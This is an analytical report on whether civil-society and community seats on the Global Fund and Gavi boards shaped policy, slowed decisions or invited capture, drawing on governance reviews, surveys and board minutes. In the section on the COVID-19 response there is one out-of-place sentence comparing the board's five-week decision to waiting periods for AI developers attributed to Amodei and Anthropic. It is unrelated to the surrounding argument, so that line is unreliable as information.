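In 2006 the board's Policy and Strategy Committee had to work out how the Global Fund could make better use of civil society and business. That September the committee's three civil-society and community delegations volunteered to draft options. In January 2007 they met in Amsterdam with grant recipients, outside analysts, and staff from the fund and UNAIDS, 23 people in all. They sent the committee seven measures to condense into a two-page proposal for the board.

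The board approved the dual-track financing policy on 27 April 2007. According to the Global Fund's *Strengthening the Role of Civil Society and the Private Sector* (2007), the board hoped the policy would speed up programmes, strengthen weaker sectors, and let countries spend more of their money by using organisations outside government. It also required the policy to fit national disease strategies and to keep extra work for countries and the secretariat to a minimum, which hints that members were worried about both. Rivers (2007), in *Main Decisions Made at Global Fund April Board Meeting*, stressed that the board recommended dual-track financing but did not require it. Applicants proposing only one kind of recipient just had to explain why.

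The evidence available at the time supported the policy. At the end of 2006, 83% of civil-society principal recipients had one of the fund's top two performance ratings, the highest share of any type of recipient. According to Rivers's summary in *Study Links Global Fund Grant Performance to Possible Contributory Factors*, Radelet and Siddiqi found that grants run by organisations outside government were 17% more likely to receive an "A", after allowing for other influences such as the size of the grant and the number of doctors in the country.

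This evidence doesn't show that the policy worked. The study's non-government category included companies and UN agencies as well as charities. More importantly, countries had chosen those recipients without being urged to, and presumably picked an NGO when they had a good one. Once the fund encouraged every country to name a recipient outside government, the new ones could well have been less capable. A proper test would compare grants made after 2007 in countries that followed the recommendation with those in similar countries that did not.

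Rivers's *Global Fund Grants with Multiple Principal Recipients*, written before the policy took effect, found that 22% of grants had an NGO, a faith-based organisation or a company as a principal recipient, and that 9% had more than one principal recipient. According to the Global Fund, civil-society organisations managed $9.25 billion, or more than 30% of country funding, in the grant cycles covering 2017 to 2022. These shares can't be read as growth from 22% to 30%, because the earlier one counts grants, while the later one counts money and includes organisations that received it indirectly.

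A larger role for civil society did not necessarily mean a larger role for affected communities. The $9.25 billion includes money managed by international charities, and the fund's data could not separate out community-led groups. amfAR (2025), an AIDS research foundation, estimated that these groups made up only 5–7% of principal recipients in recent grant cycles and received an even smaller share of the money.

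### Gavi's minimum share for civil society

Gavi took up a similar question in 2021. It supports vaccination programmes largely through governments, which may not want to share that support with civil-society groups. A 2018 evaluation had found that Gavi lacked a clear vision for working with civil society and funded it inefficiently. Local partners had received an average of only 2% of one funding stream, which pays for technical help to countries.

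Gavi's secretariat spent 18 months developing a new approach with the civil-society constituency. According to the *Civil Society and Community Engagement Approach* (2021), the secretariat then offered the Programme and Policy Committee two ways to fund this approach. Gavi could require governments to involve civil society in designing grants, but let them decide how much to give it. Or Gavi could reserve for civil society a minimum share, such as 10%, of the funds for health systems and technical help. A government that wanted to give less would have to justify this to independent reviewers.

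Most committee members cautiously preferred the minimum share because other approaches had achieved little. But they also feared that it would complicate grants, weaken governments' control over their own programmes and make governments and charities compete for the same money. The committee asked for more consultation, which delayed the funding decision from June to December 2021. Kates and colleagues reported that by June 2022 Gavi had earmarked 10% of three funding streams for civil society.

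Civil society's single vote could not have forced the proposal through. The secretariat wrote it after a critical evaluation gave it a reason to act, and most of the committee agreed. The constituency influenced the proposal by helping to develop it. It might have done so without a seat, though having one probably made the secretariat more likely to ask. Both funds ended up with a norm that governments could depart from if they explained why, but Gavi adopted its version 14 years after the Global Fund. The delay could reflect the Global Fund's stronger civil-society seats, or AIDS activists being better organised than vaccination charities, and the two cases can't separate these explanations.

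Gavi planned to evaluate the approach at the end of its 2021–2025 strategy. In the meantime, it meant to track the share of budgets that went to civil society. That share measures funding, not whether more children got vaccinated. The 2021 paper also proposed collecting vaccination rates from the areas where civil-society organisations worked.

### Who shapes decisions inside Gavi's board

Jung's doctoral thesis, *The Political Dynamics of Decision-Making in Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance (GAVI)* (2023), offers a rare view of how board members with little voting power might still have influence. Jung read board documents, interviewed people involved with Gavi, and observed board meetings in 2020 and 2021 without taking part. The thesis follows decisions about COVAX, the scheme through which Gavi and its partners tried to share COVID-19 vaccines fairly. Three were especially controversial: how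 far poorer countries should share the cost of doses, whether to set up a humanitarian buffer (a reserve for people whom national campaigns might miss, such as refugees), and whether to create a temporary steering committee.

The board's decisions reflected more than the interests of its most powerful members. Jung found that members often stepped outside their formal roles, and that discussion in and around meetings changed how they saw their own interests. This made consensus possible between members whose interests had seemed opposed. The secretariat also had its own agenda. It drew authority from its expertise, its moral standing, its mandate in COVAX and its role in consulting everyone else. Jung calls this last source "consultative authority".

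If members can persuade one another in this way, counting votes understates what a single civil-society member can do. But Jung also links a constituency's influence to its ability to prepare for meetings and its history of working with Gavi, and here civil society is often at a disadvantage. Informants told Kates and colleagues that civil-society members usually lack staff to digest board papers for them, as ministries and donors have, and that many do the work unpaid. New members have a lot to learn, and steady turnover makes it hard for their delegations to become skilled at the process.

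Jung studied the whole board during an emergency, when most meetings were online, and relied partly on members' descriptions of their own conduct. The thesis therefore can't isolate what the civil-society seat added. Consensus also didn't guarantee that a decision would work. Gavi's June 2021 minutes (Gavi, 2021) record that members were concerned about how the humanitarian buffer would operate in practice, and that legal liability questions could not be resolved without the manufacturers.

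### Institutions that gave civil society less

If seats make a difference, institutions without them should do worse on the things civil society cares about. Kates and colleagues scored their 14 institutions on six measures of formal inclusion, such as board seats, voting rights and support for representatives. The Global Fund met all six and Gavi five. The measures don't assess whether an institution made better decisions. The table lists civil society's position at seven of the institutions in June 2022 and the evidence of its influence.

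| Institution | Position of civil society | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Three of 20 votes | Informants credited its ability to block |
| Gavi | One of 27 votes | Gavi reserved a share of three funding streams |
| UNAIDS | Five seats, no vote | By the board's own account, NGOs take a full part in decisions |
| Global Financing Facility (maternal and child health) | Two seats on an advisory group that meets before the deciding committee | One informant saw some influence |
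| World Health Organization | No seat; may speak briefly at the annual assembly | Informants saw little, because states often settle matters beforehand |
| ACT-Accelerator (COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines) | Two seats on an advisory council | Critics faulted the lack of meaningful engagement |
| CEPI (vaccine development) | No reserved seat | An external review asked for a stronger civil-society voice |

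For civil-society and community members, having a vote seems to matter less than taking part before others have made up their minds. This would help explain why a study of 18 global health partnerships found little documentary evidence of their influence.

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is a useful comparison because it ran COVAX alongside Gavi. After the president of Médecins Sans Frontières left CEPI's board in 2018, the charity complained that civil society had no representative there. *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* (Ravelo, 2022) reported on a review that CEPI had commissioned of its COVID-19 vaccine contracts. The reviewers thought CEPI's commitment to fair access was robust, but that some of the wording in its policy could support opposite conclusions. They suggested adding a civil-society member, another member from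 a poorer country, or both to the committee that advises on access. By then, CEPI had appointed the head of Amref Health Africa, a health charity, to its board, although it did not reserve the seat for civil society.

The contracts were confidential, and CEPI published only a summary of their access provisions, but board members could ask to see the full agreements. A civil-society member could therefore have checked terms that outside campaigners could not see, but probably could not have published them.

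It is much harder to show that such a seat would have got vaccines to poor countries sooner. Gavi had a voting civil-society member throughout and faced many of the same complaints. At its June 2021 meeting, members from implementing countries reported that some countries could not give second doses to the few people who had received a first. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply, and no allocation of seats at Gavi or CEPI could have changed that.

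The founders of the Pandemic Fund, which pays for countries to prepare for outbreaks, had to decide whether civil-society groups would be observers or voting members of its board. In 2022 the World Bank's white paper raised the possibility of admitting them as observers, citing the need to balance inclusivity with "simplicity and efficiency". Campaigners objected, and the US government's comments left room for either arrangement. When the fund opened later that year, civil society had two of the board's 21 votes. It won those votes before it had any seat on the board.

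Statistical studies cover far more institutions, though they rarely look at voting seats. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) measured the performance of international organisations partly from governments' evaluations and found that they performed better when they were independent of their member states in practice. Lall argued that formal rules can't guarantee this independence, which depends on the technical complexity of an organisation's work and on its alliances with groups outside government. This supports close working partnerships with civil society more than any particular number of seats.

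*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and colleagues, 2022) followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and measured the yearly growth in their output of decisions. Access for non-state groups was associated with higher output in organisations where states relied more on majority voting. This is some evidence against the fear that outsiders halt decision-making. But output doesn't measure the quality of decisions, and access usually meant attending and speaking without a vote.

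### Did the seats bring in more money?

Campaigners have helped the Global Fund raise money, but they did much of this without the board seats. Friends of the Global Fight, founded in 2003 to lobby in Washington, is a separate organisation, as are its counterparts in Japan, Europe and Africa. The Global Fund credited the American group and its allies with consistently getting Congress to provide more than the original budget requests. However, the fund is not a neutral judge of its supporters, and Congress might have raised the sums anyway.

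Debt2Health also began outside the board. Under the scheme, a creditor country forgives a debt if the debtor puts part of the money into Global Fund programmes. Two campaign groups, the Global AIDS Alliance and Advocacy International, studied the idea in 2005, and the board approved a pilot in April 2007 that could raise up to $250 million. The groups needed the board's approval, but they didn't need a board vote of their own.

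Kates and colleagues suggest that direct involvement in governance may create a constituency that wants an institution to succeed and will lobby for it. This is plausible, and many Global Fund advocates talk about the fund as something they helped to build. However, the latest pledges don't show an obvious advantage. In 2025 the Global Fund raised 63% of its target and Gavi about 76%, although civil society has a much weaker position on Gavi's board. Each fund sets its own target and appeals to donors differently, so the comparison can't show that the seats are useless for fundraising. But showing that they raise money would take better evidence than the size of the Global Fund's budget.

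### Would activism have been enough?

Activism, donors' money or capable staff, rather than the seats, might have produced the same results. Much of the history fits this explanation. Treatment activists helped create the political momentum for the Global Fund and bring down the price of medicines, as Global Health Watch's *The Global Fund* recounts, and they did so before the board existed. In March 2004, three months before the Communities delegation could vote, the board chose Hélène Rossert of the French charity AIDES as its Vice-Chair. Most people had expected India's health minister to win, but she withdrew before the vote for the sake of unity.

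Civil society has also had influence on a programme that has no board. PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, answers to the State Department and Congress, and in 2013 it began formally including civil society in its yearly country plans. Kates and colleagues cite an analysis which found that PEPFAR accepted nearly 500 civil-society recommendations, in full or in part, in the 2020–2021 planning round. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many it rejected, and PEPFAR may already have intended to do some of what was recommended. Still, requiring officials to consult people and explain how they used the advice can evidently achieve something even when those people have no vote.

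Donors and staff also took part in the Global Fund's decisions. Secretariat staff attended the Amsterdam meeting that worked on the 2007 options. The United States, the fund's largest donor, chaired the Finance and Audit Committee, to which the board sent the costing of dual-track financing. The U.S. Government also planned to monitor the policy closely. The three delegations would have had little chance of getting the policy adopted if the United States had strongly opposed it.

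Dual-track financing is still hard to explain by activism alone. The three delegations could volunteer to write the options because they already sat on the committee that had to answer the question. Outside campaigners could have lobbied for the same policy, but someone else would have decided which measures the committee considered.

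## Did the seats slow the boards or weaken their oversight?

The Global Fund's board is slow at some things, and its oversight has had serious gaps. Reviewers have mostly blamed the board's size, paperwork and rapid turnover, and a lack of trust between the board and the staff. Like every seat, the civil-society and community seats add to some of these problems, but it is hard to find a delay that would have disappeared without them. Most of the detailed evidence concerns the Global Fund rather than Gavi.

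### Four reviews in ten years

The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General, which audits the fund and investigates misuse of its money, completed its *Governance Review* in June 2014. The office's staff interviewed 49 current and former board and committee members, analysed 1,007 pages of meeting transcripts and reviewed 901 board decisions. They rated the board effective at setting strategy, committing money, and working with partners to raise funds, but wanted it to improve at its other three functions: assessing the fund's performance, managing risk and overseeing its own governance.

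An average of 199 people attended each meeting. Only 45% of delegates returned for a second meeting, and the secretariat sent 88% of board documents late. Members from implementing countries held seven of the 20 votes but took only 27% of the voting members' speaking time. The donors and the three civil-society and community members took the rest.

The inspector general's follow-up, the Global Fund's *Governance Review* (2017), found that attendance at meetings was still above 200 after the board had redesigned its committees. Meetings averaged nine agenda items a day, with sessions of 52 minutes. Items that were only for information took up between 50% and 72% of agenda time and, by the review's page counts, most of the papers.

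| Board meeting | Pages for decision | Pages for information | Share for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 133 | 355 | 73% |
| November 2015 | 184 | 351 | 66% |
| April 2016 | 231 | 395 | 63% |
| November 2016 | 253 | 608 | 71% |

The total rose by about three-quarters in 19 months. In that time, constituencies replaced two-thirds of the board members and alternates, so most of the people reading the longer packs were new to the work. The inspector general thought the board had improved since 2014, but still marked the same three functions as needing work. The board's leaders asked the office to hold back the report until they had an action plan, and it came out after they finished the plan in May 2018.

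Consultants carried out the next two reviews. For *The Global Fund Governance Performance Assessment* (2021), Nestor, Genberg and colleagues collected 80 survey responses (an 86% response rate), held 31 interviews and watched the autumn 2020 meetings online. They praised the fund's results and leadership, but noted that only seven of the 28 board members had extensive experience of leading large organisations. They recommended extending terms from two years to three.

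Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024) draws on 128 survey responses, 49 interviews and observation of the November 2023 board meeting. Survey respondents in 2021 and 2024 rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average score for the number of items on the board's agenda fell from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.15 in 2024.

The inspector general's counts of pages, minutes and attendance are the strongest evidence in these reviews. Much of the rest is opinion from people who sit on the board or work for it.

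### "My constituency first"

The lowest score in the 2024 survey was 0.07, for the statement that board members act in the interests of the Global Fund as a whole rather than those of particular constituencies. The highest was 1.31, for "My constituency effectively contributes and participates in Board meetings." Respondents were judging the whole board in the first case and their own delegation in the second, so the gap may partly reflect a tendency to rate oneself favorably.

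The overall score of 0.07 is almost neutral, but board members and alternates gave the statement 0.18 and senior staff gave it -0.73. More than half of the staff disagreed with it, compared with about a quarter of the board. Staff see the consequences of a divided board, though they also have a reason to prefer a board that asks for less.

The complaint is old. In the 2021 survey a similar statement also came last, with 0.2. In a survey that the inspector general cited in 2017, 54% of respondents doubted that the board struck the right balance. An assessment two years earlier had described the attitude as "my constituency first". The wording changed between surveys, so these figures don't show whether the problem got worse.

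Constituency seats do affect how meetings run. Delegations agree on their positions beforehand, and many members read out a prepared statement because they have no authority to depart from it. Morrow Sodali reported that packed agendas typically left time for one round of comments and a reply from the staff, and in November 2023 some votes took place before members had answers to all their questions. The votes were quick, but the board tested the staff's proposals less.

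The board also avoids choosing between priorities. It costed its 2023–2028 strategy assuming donors would give $18 billion, but they pledged $15.7 billion and the board did not decide what to drop. One interviewee complained that 20 constituencies ask management for 20 different things without discussing them together. That leaves the staff to choose, which weakens oversight more than a late decision would.

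Civil-society and community members are part of this pattern but did not create it. In 2024 donors were less comfortable than implementers with challenging others at meetings (0.08 against 0.50), although in 2021 they were slightly more comfortable. Other constituencies also need time to consult. The fund's procedures call for papers three weeks before a board meeting, and one interviewee described sending 600 pages to a constituency of ten countries that had to translate them and collect comments. A board without civil society would still need those weeks for its regional members.

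### A purchasing platform and a pandemic

Wambo.org is the Global Fund's online purchasing platform, which grant recipients use to order medicines, tests and other supplies. In 2016 the fund considered allowing purchases with other money, such as governments' own health budgets. The committees backed a change unanimously, but the board overturned their decision in November. The board allowed a limited pilot in 2017 and approved a full policy only in July 2026, almost ten years after the first attempt.

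The inspector general cited the reversal as an example of the board reopening work that its committees had finished, and blamed a lack of trust between the board and its committees. The office did not name the objectors or give their reasons, so the case can't be counted against civil society. If everyone voted, the three civil-society and community members could not have blocked the change without an ally, though they could have helped to prevent a consensus.

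Another explanation is the committees' membership. Only about a quarter of committee members also belonged to the board, and 70% of those were alternates, so most of the people who voted in November had not taken part in the agreement they were asked to confirm. When interviewees complained in 2014 that delegations supported proposals in committee and then opposed them at the board, one voting member replied that the board might have more information by then. On that view, some reversals are a sign that oversight is working.

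The board overturned a committee recommendation on performance targets at the same November meeting and approved targets in March 2017. The previous indicators had taken longer. The board asked for them in November 2011 and approved them two years later, with some parts unfinished, according to the Global Fund's 2014 review. By then, nearly two years of the five-year strategy they were supposed to measure had passed.

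The board moved much faster when COVID-19 arrived, although the three delegations had the same votes as before. On 4 March 2020 the fund told countries that they could redirect part of their grants to the new disease. That month the Chair and Vice-Chair agreed an expedited process for urgent decisions, after consulting the committee leaders and holding calls with constituencies. On 9 April, five weeks after the announcement, the board approved a separate response fund of up to $500 million.

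In the survey by Nestor and colleagues, 82% of respondents agreed that the expedited process had been efficient. They were less satisfied with the quality of debate in online meetings, which scored 0.4, one of the lowest results. The faster process also took work, with the board holding 40 informal calls and meetings between its formal sessions from March to November 2020.

This comparison shows that a board with civil-society seats can decide quickly, but not that it usually will. Everyone agreed the pandemic was urgent, and giving countries more money meets less opposition than changing how they buy medicines. A five-week decision would fit within Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI developers, but not within Anthropic's own 14 days.

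The board rarely waits for a meeting to approve routine grants. Between November 2014 and November 2016, 38% of its decisions were about committing money, and most of these were electronic approvals of funding. The slow decisions were mainly about rules and strategy, on which delegations had settled positions to defend.

### The 2011 crisis and the search for a director

The Global Fund board's worst failure of oversight became public in January 2011, when news reports described heavy misuse of grant money in several countries, which the fund's own inspector general had uncovered. Germany and other donors suspended payments, and the board brought in an independent panel. By January 2012 the executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, had announced his resignation.

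The panel concluded that the board's structure did not allow efficient, timely governance, according to the history of past reviews in the Global Fund's 2017 report. It accused the board of selective micromanagement, and criticised constituencies for choosing members as representatives rather than for their professional knowledge. Its examples came from governments. Donors tended to send mid-level officials who worked mainly on HIV, and recipient countries usually chose health ministers. The panel also found that the fund's grants were subject to plenty of audits, but nobody seemed to coordinate them.

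Civil society shared responsibility for this as a voting part of the board, but so did eight public donors with far more staff to check where their money went. In 2009, before the scandal, the fund's five-year evaluation had also reported that board members had reached the limit of the information they could process, and that operational detail was crowding out strategy.

The board then adopted new by-laws and committees, but its control of risk remained weak. By June 2014 it had never reviewed the fund's register of major risks, which it was supposed to do every year. Staff had presented three revised versions of the risk policy to a committee since April 2013, but none had reached the board. In 2017 the board still had not defined how much risk the fund should accept, and 57% of its attention to risk went to recovering misspent money. The inspector general attributed this to divided responsibilities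 and a lack of expertise, problems that could also occur on a board made up only of governments.

In early 2017 the Global Fund's board abandoned its search for a new executive director and started again, choosing Peter Sands, a former bank chief executive, that November. During the first search, someone leaked confidential information to the press. The inspector general presented the leak as a sign of low trust but did not identify the person responsible. The office also mentioned, without naming it, a constituency that had put confidential material on its website.

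These incidents point to a drawback of representation. A delegation that answers to hundreds of organisations has good reasons to share what it learns, while job candidates need confidentiality. But a donor government or a company can leak too, and nobody has shown that civil society did so here. Board members and staff later seemed content with the board's role in these appointments. In 2024 its involvement in choosing the executive director scored 1.28, the third-highest result in the survey.

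### Which delays belong to the civil-society seats?

Simple arithmetic helps separate the effect of these seats from that of a large board. There are 25 delegations besides the Chair, Vice-Chair and Executive Director. If each speaks for two minutes on an agenda item, that takes 50 minutes, almost an entire average session. Without the two NGO delegations and the Communities delegation, it would take 44 minutes. If each of the 28 members had ten people present, a full meeting would have 280 people, or 250 without those three delegations.

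The table applies the same test to the other main explanations.

| Source of delay | Evidence | Likely effect of removing the three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Board size | About 200 people at meetings and 52-minute sessions | Small: 22 delegations would remain |
| Paperwork | Most pages are only for information | Small: donors ask for much of the detail |
| Turnover | Two-thirds of members and alternates replaced in 19 months | Small: implementing countries had the highest turnover in 2014 |
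| Consultation | Papers due three weeks ahead | Small: regional members also need the time |
| Distrust | The board reopens committees' work | Unknown: reviewers did not measure it by constituency |
| Double two-thirds rule | Reports of threats to block decisions | Possibly large for implementer vetoes, none for donor vetoes |

The voting rule is the most plausible way for civil society to slow the board. In 2014, interviewees told the inspector general that minorities frequently threatened to block decisions, which led to bargaining in the corridors and compromises that few people liked. The three civil society delegations need only one ally to block a decision. However, the inspector general's office could not confirm these accounts from other evidence, and the public record did not show how individual members had voted. One voting member asked how many decisions a minority had blocked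 since the fund began, and saw no evidence that the rule harmed decisions. Another argued that the rule protected implementers.

The inspector general's office floated raising the threshold for blocking a decision to six votes in either group, or ten in total. The two NGO members and the Communities member would then have needed three allies from the implementer group instead of one, or seven across the whole board. That might have sped up some decisions, but it would also have made it easier to override the members with the least money and staff, unless they could win over several governments.

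Reviewers disagree about how well prepared civil society is. Kates and colleagues heard of understaffed delegations, but Nestor and colleagues grouped civil society with the donors as having more resources than many implementing countries. Nestor and colleagues also found that some civil-society constituencies promote an alternate to full member, so the new member already has experience. These delegations may therefore lose less knowledge between meetings than government delegations do.

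Gavi would be a useful comparison because its voting rule is simpler and its board members serve three years rather than two. But in July 2026 Gavi was still planning its outside evaluation, so it had no equivalent scores to compare with the Global Fund's. The limited evidence suggests that weak civil-society representation doesn't guarantee speed, since Gavi's 2021 decision on funding civil-society groups was delayed by six months while a committee sought more consultation.

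### Should a smaller board do the supervising?

Reformers have suggested separating representation from supervision. Bernard Rivers, the founder of Aidspan, criticised the board in 2014 and proposed a two-tier structure in which a large body speaks for the constituencies and a smaller one oversees the staff.

Nestor and colleagues developed a version of this idea seven years later. A Constituency Assembly would meet once or twice a year, keep the existing weighting of votes, approve long-term plans and appoint the board's leaders. The board below it would gain independent voting members, some from business, and would no longer need the double two-thirds rule. To protect the constituencies, the assembly would need a large majority to appoint an independent member but only a simple majority to dismiss one. The consultants suggested considering this but did not formally recommend it.

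The proposal could reduce the influence of constituency interests on day-to-day oversight. But civil society would risk trading a regular vote on the board for one in an assembly that meets rarely and sees finished proposals. Nestor and colleagues expected the assembly to strengthen the constituencies' voice, but that would depend on whether it could send a plan back and how much the smaller board chose to tell it.

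Defenders of the present board rely mainly on the 2024 assessment by Morrow Sodali, which found the board effective overall. Some interviewees thought it performed much better than similar boards. The consultants called its size large but appropriate, because dropping a few seats would save little time and could silence important groups. This is a reasonable judgement, but it rests heavily on the views of insiders, and fund officials commented on the report before it was final. In the board's own 2016 survey, only 48% of respondents thought it was the right size.

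Boards can also save time without changing any seats. The World Bank limits how long its directors can speak, and the International Monetary Fund discourages them from reading out written statements. Morrow Sodali suggested that the Global Fund hear all the prepared statements in one opening session and have the Chair summarise the disagreements the board needed to settle. This would do nothing about a veto, but it would give members more time to question the staff and one another.

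The board has put off the larger question of its structure since its first year. A working group examined its size and voting rule in 2002 but made no recommendation because the existing compromise had been delicate. After the 2014 review, another committee found no majority for any alternative and suggested returning to the subject around 2019 or 2020. At a retreat in February 2026, members again discussed whether the division between donors and implementers still made sense.

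In July 2026 the subject came back to the board as a problem of capacity. The Global Fund's *Governance Effectiveness* (2026), a paper for discussion rather than decision, set out 13 aspects of governance and described too little, too much and "about right" for each. With too little voice, the people affected go unheard, and with too much, "everyone expects a say on everything". Too much consultation delays or replaces decisions. The secretariat proposed shorter agendas and fewer repeated items, and warned of two opposite risks, "governance drag" and a weaker voice for implementers.

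Budget pressure affects both risks. The Global Fund had raised $12.6 billion for its next round of grants and expected to give every country less than before. Its operating budget was also under pressure, including its funding for implementer constituencies. Cutting that funding would save money and might shorten some discussions, but the civil-society and community delegations would have the same votes with less time and help to decide how to use them.

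## Did the seats invite capture, and by whom?

The clearest case of outside pressure on either fund came from a donor government. In July 2026 the United States, which then had no seat on Gavi's board, released $600 million to Gavi after Gavi agreed to work towards replacing several of its vaccines. Evidence of capture through the civil-society seats is weaker. NGOs have used those seats to win rules that bring NGOs more grant money, but governments could depart from the rules if they gave a reason. Vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation are well placed to steer decisions, though there is little public evidence that they have.

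### NGOs that run the programmes they vote on

An NGO that runs programmes with a fund's money gains from bigger grants and from rules that favour NGOs, and it has reason not to antagonise the donors who pay for those grants. A board member from such an NGO might push too hard on some questions and keep quiet on others.

Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée (2018) give the best count of who fills these seats in *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health*. In late 2017 they read the public documents of 18 partnerships, including the Global Fund and Gavi, and classified the 274 people on the main decision-making bodies. On average, NGOs and affected communities held 10.3% of the seats and the private sector held 23.7%. Four boards had nobody from an NGO or an affected community.

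The private sector's lead comes partly from partnerships that develop drugs and vaccines. Business people filled half the board of Medicines for Malaria Venture and 57% of the TB Alliance's. The Global Fund is far from the average, with three votes for civil society and communities and one for companies. Gavi is closer, with two votes for vaccine makers and one for civil society.

Three-quarters of the 31 civil-society and community members came from international NGOs that carried out the partnerships' grants and programmes. Only seven people represented patients or affected communities, and two of those were doctors whom a drug-development partnership had classed as patient advocates. Fifteen of the 18 partnerships described civil society as a partner in running programmes, and ten expected it to help raise money. Only eight mentioned a role in global decisions, and only five mentioned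 a watchdog role.

None of this measures influence, as Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée acknowledge, because a member from a large NGO may oppose the donors and a patient may defer to them. The documents don't show why the seats went to these organisations. The partnerships may have kept more critical groups out, or those groups may have stayed away to protect their independence. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée also cite a 2008 review by Doyle and Patel, which warned about opaque selection of representatives and said that NGOs dependent on donors' money are less likely to challenge the status quo.

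The Global Fund's history offers some evidence of self-interest. Its civil-society and community delegations drafted the options behind dual-track financing, and Gavi's civil-society constituency helped to develop the minimum share. Both rules steer money to NGOs. An honest advocate for patients could have supported them because NGOs sometimes reach people whom ministries don't, but a lobby for NGOs would have asked for the same rules. amfAR's estimate that community-led groups received very little of the money gives some support to the self-interest explanation.

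NGOs have had trouble obtaining their minimum share of Gavi funding, even if that share was a result of capture. Gavi's December 2025 board minutes record one member's warning that the amount governments report giving to civil-society organisations still differs from the amount those organisations receive.

The Global Fund's main safeguard is disclosure. Chang, Rusu and Kohler (2021), in a study of the fund's anti-corruption measures, report that the share of board members who completed a declaration of interests rose from 76% in 2014 to 100% in 2019. The fund set up an Ethics Office in 2016. In 2018 the office identified 177 conflicts of interest, cleared 82, attached conditions to 73 and left 17 uncleared. The rules have some force, because people whose conflicts were not cleared could not take the post or had to step down.

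But these rules apply to one person at a time. They can catch a member whose employer is about to win a contract, but they are much less suited to an interest that a whole constituency shares, such as NGOs' interest in a rule that sends money to NGOs. Reports back to the constituency, such as the one the Developing Country NGO Delegation published after the July 2026 meeting, help its members see what their delegation did. They are a weak check on this kind of conflict, though, because many of the readers share it.

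### Conflicts in the country committees

The conflict of interest is greater in the national committees that prepare grant proposals. Each committee nominates the organisations that will manage the money and then oversees their work, and its members can include people from those organisations.

Kapilashrami and O'Brien studied these committees in India. In a 2012 article quoted by Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée, they concluded that the label "civil society" played down differences in power between the institutions it covered and hid the role of outsiders behind talk of national autonomy. A committee could therefore fill its civil-society places without giving small local groups any real say.

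A 2013 study by Harmer and colleagues found that in three former Soviet countries, the Global Fund's support made NGOs more professional and led governments to trust them more. But it also made the NGOs compete for the same money, which caused resentment and weakened their joint campaigning without any need for bribes or threats.

The Global Fund approved a code of ethical conduct for committee members in April 2019. It restricts conflicts of interest and requires members to prevent, detect and oppose corruption. Each committee is responsible for fulfilling the code, which is a poor arrangement when the members with conflicts are also the most powerful. The studies from India and the former Soviet countries are older than the code, so they aren't evidence of whether it helped.

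### Vaccine makers on the board that shapes their market

Gavi's board decides which vaccines to support, how fast to introduce them and how to weigh low prices against a secure supply. The vaccine makers' two votes are not enough to pass or block a proposal, but the seats let companies hear other members' views and make their own case while the board is still deciding its strategy.

Gavi's main safeguard is recusal, in which members with a stake in a decision withdraw from it. In December 2025 the board was cutting programmes to fit a smaller budget. It also created country vaccine budgets, which set aside a sum for each country's vaccines and guarantee funding for certain vaccines. The table shows who withdrew from four of the decisions. The last three columns apply Gavi's two-thirds rule and assume that every other member voted.

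| Decision | Members who withdrew | Votes left | Needed to pass | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner budget, including procurement fees | UNICEF | 26 | 18 | 9 |
| Pace of the malaria, hexavalent and other vaccine programmes | Both vaccine makers, UNICEF, World Bank, research institutes, civil society | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| Minimum and maximum health-system funding per country | UNICEF, World Bank, research institutes, civil society | 23 | 16 | 8 |
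| Which vaccines to guarantee | Both vaccine makers, UNICEF, WHO, World Bank, research institutes, civil society | 20 | 14 | 7 |

The companies did withdraw from the decisions that most affected their sales. So did the civil-society member, presumably because civil-society groups can receive Gavi's money. That left five donors, five recipient countries, the Gates Foundation and nine unaffiliated members to choose the guaranteed vaccines. The donors and the Gates Foundation together were one vote short of the number needed to block a decision.

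Donors and recipient countries also had a stake in that choice, because donors pay for the vaccines and recipient countries use them. They have seats because of those stakes, so recusing them too would leave almost nobody to vote. The recusal rule applies to organisations that Gavi pays, but not to its donors.

Recusal also limits discussion less than it limits voting. At the same meeting, the board gave guidance on Gavi's market-shaping strategy for 2026 to 2030, which covers prices, competition and supply. Industry representatives asked Gavi to consider rising costs, consult them closely about suppliers that might leave the market, and preserve incentives for innovation. They also questioned whether Gavi's contingency fund was large enough. The secretariat promised to continue its close dialogue with industry and partners.

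Gavi handles the most commercially sensitive matters in a separate Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee. The 14 members appointed from January 2026 include three donor representatives and the civil-society alternate, but nobody from a vaccine company. Excluding companies from the committee is a stronger safeguard than recusal because they don't see the discussion at all. Industry does, however, have a place on the Governance Committee, which checks the people constituencies choose for the board.

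Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has argued for years that Gavi pays large manufacturers too much. Its main example is a $1.5 billion scheme, funded by five governments and the Gates Foundation, that subsidised early doses of pneumococcal vaccine from Pfizer and GSK. MSF objected that both companies were already earning billions from these vaccines in richer countries. Defenders reply that the subsidy gave the companies a reason to build production capacity for countries that could not pay much, and that the vaccine reached those countries unusually soon.

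Even if Médecins Sans Frontières is right about the price, the companies' seats don't explain it well. Donors designed and paid for the scheme, and for years only two companies made a suitable vaccine, so they could have driven a hard bargain without board seats. The seats probably matter more for sharing information. Gavi's interests and the companies' partly coincide there, because a board that wants a secure supply needs to know when a supplier is thinking of leaving.

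### Donor seats follow the money

At both funds the donors decide among themselves who fills their seats, mainly according to how much each one gives. The Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018) sets out the arithmetic for its eight public-donor seats. A donor group's share combines three figures:

- its contributions in the current fundraising round, weighted at 50%
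- its contributions in the three years before that, weighted at 30%
- its contributions in the three years before those, weighted at 20%

A share of 12.5% of the total guarantees a seat. Donors then fill the remaining seats in order of size, and a group with less than 6% normally gets none.

The formula limits the largest donors as well as the smallest. In a worked example in the paper, a donor that provides 33% of the money still gets one seat and would need three allies in the donor group to block a decision.

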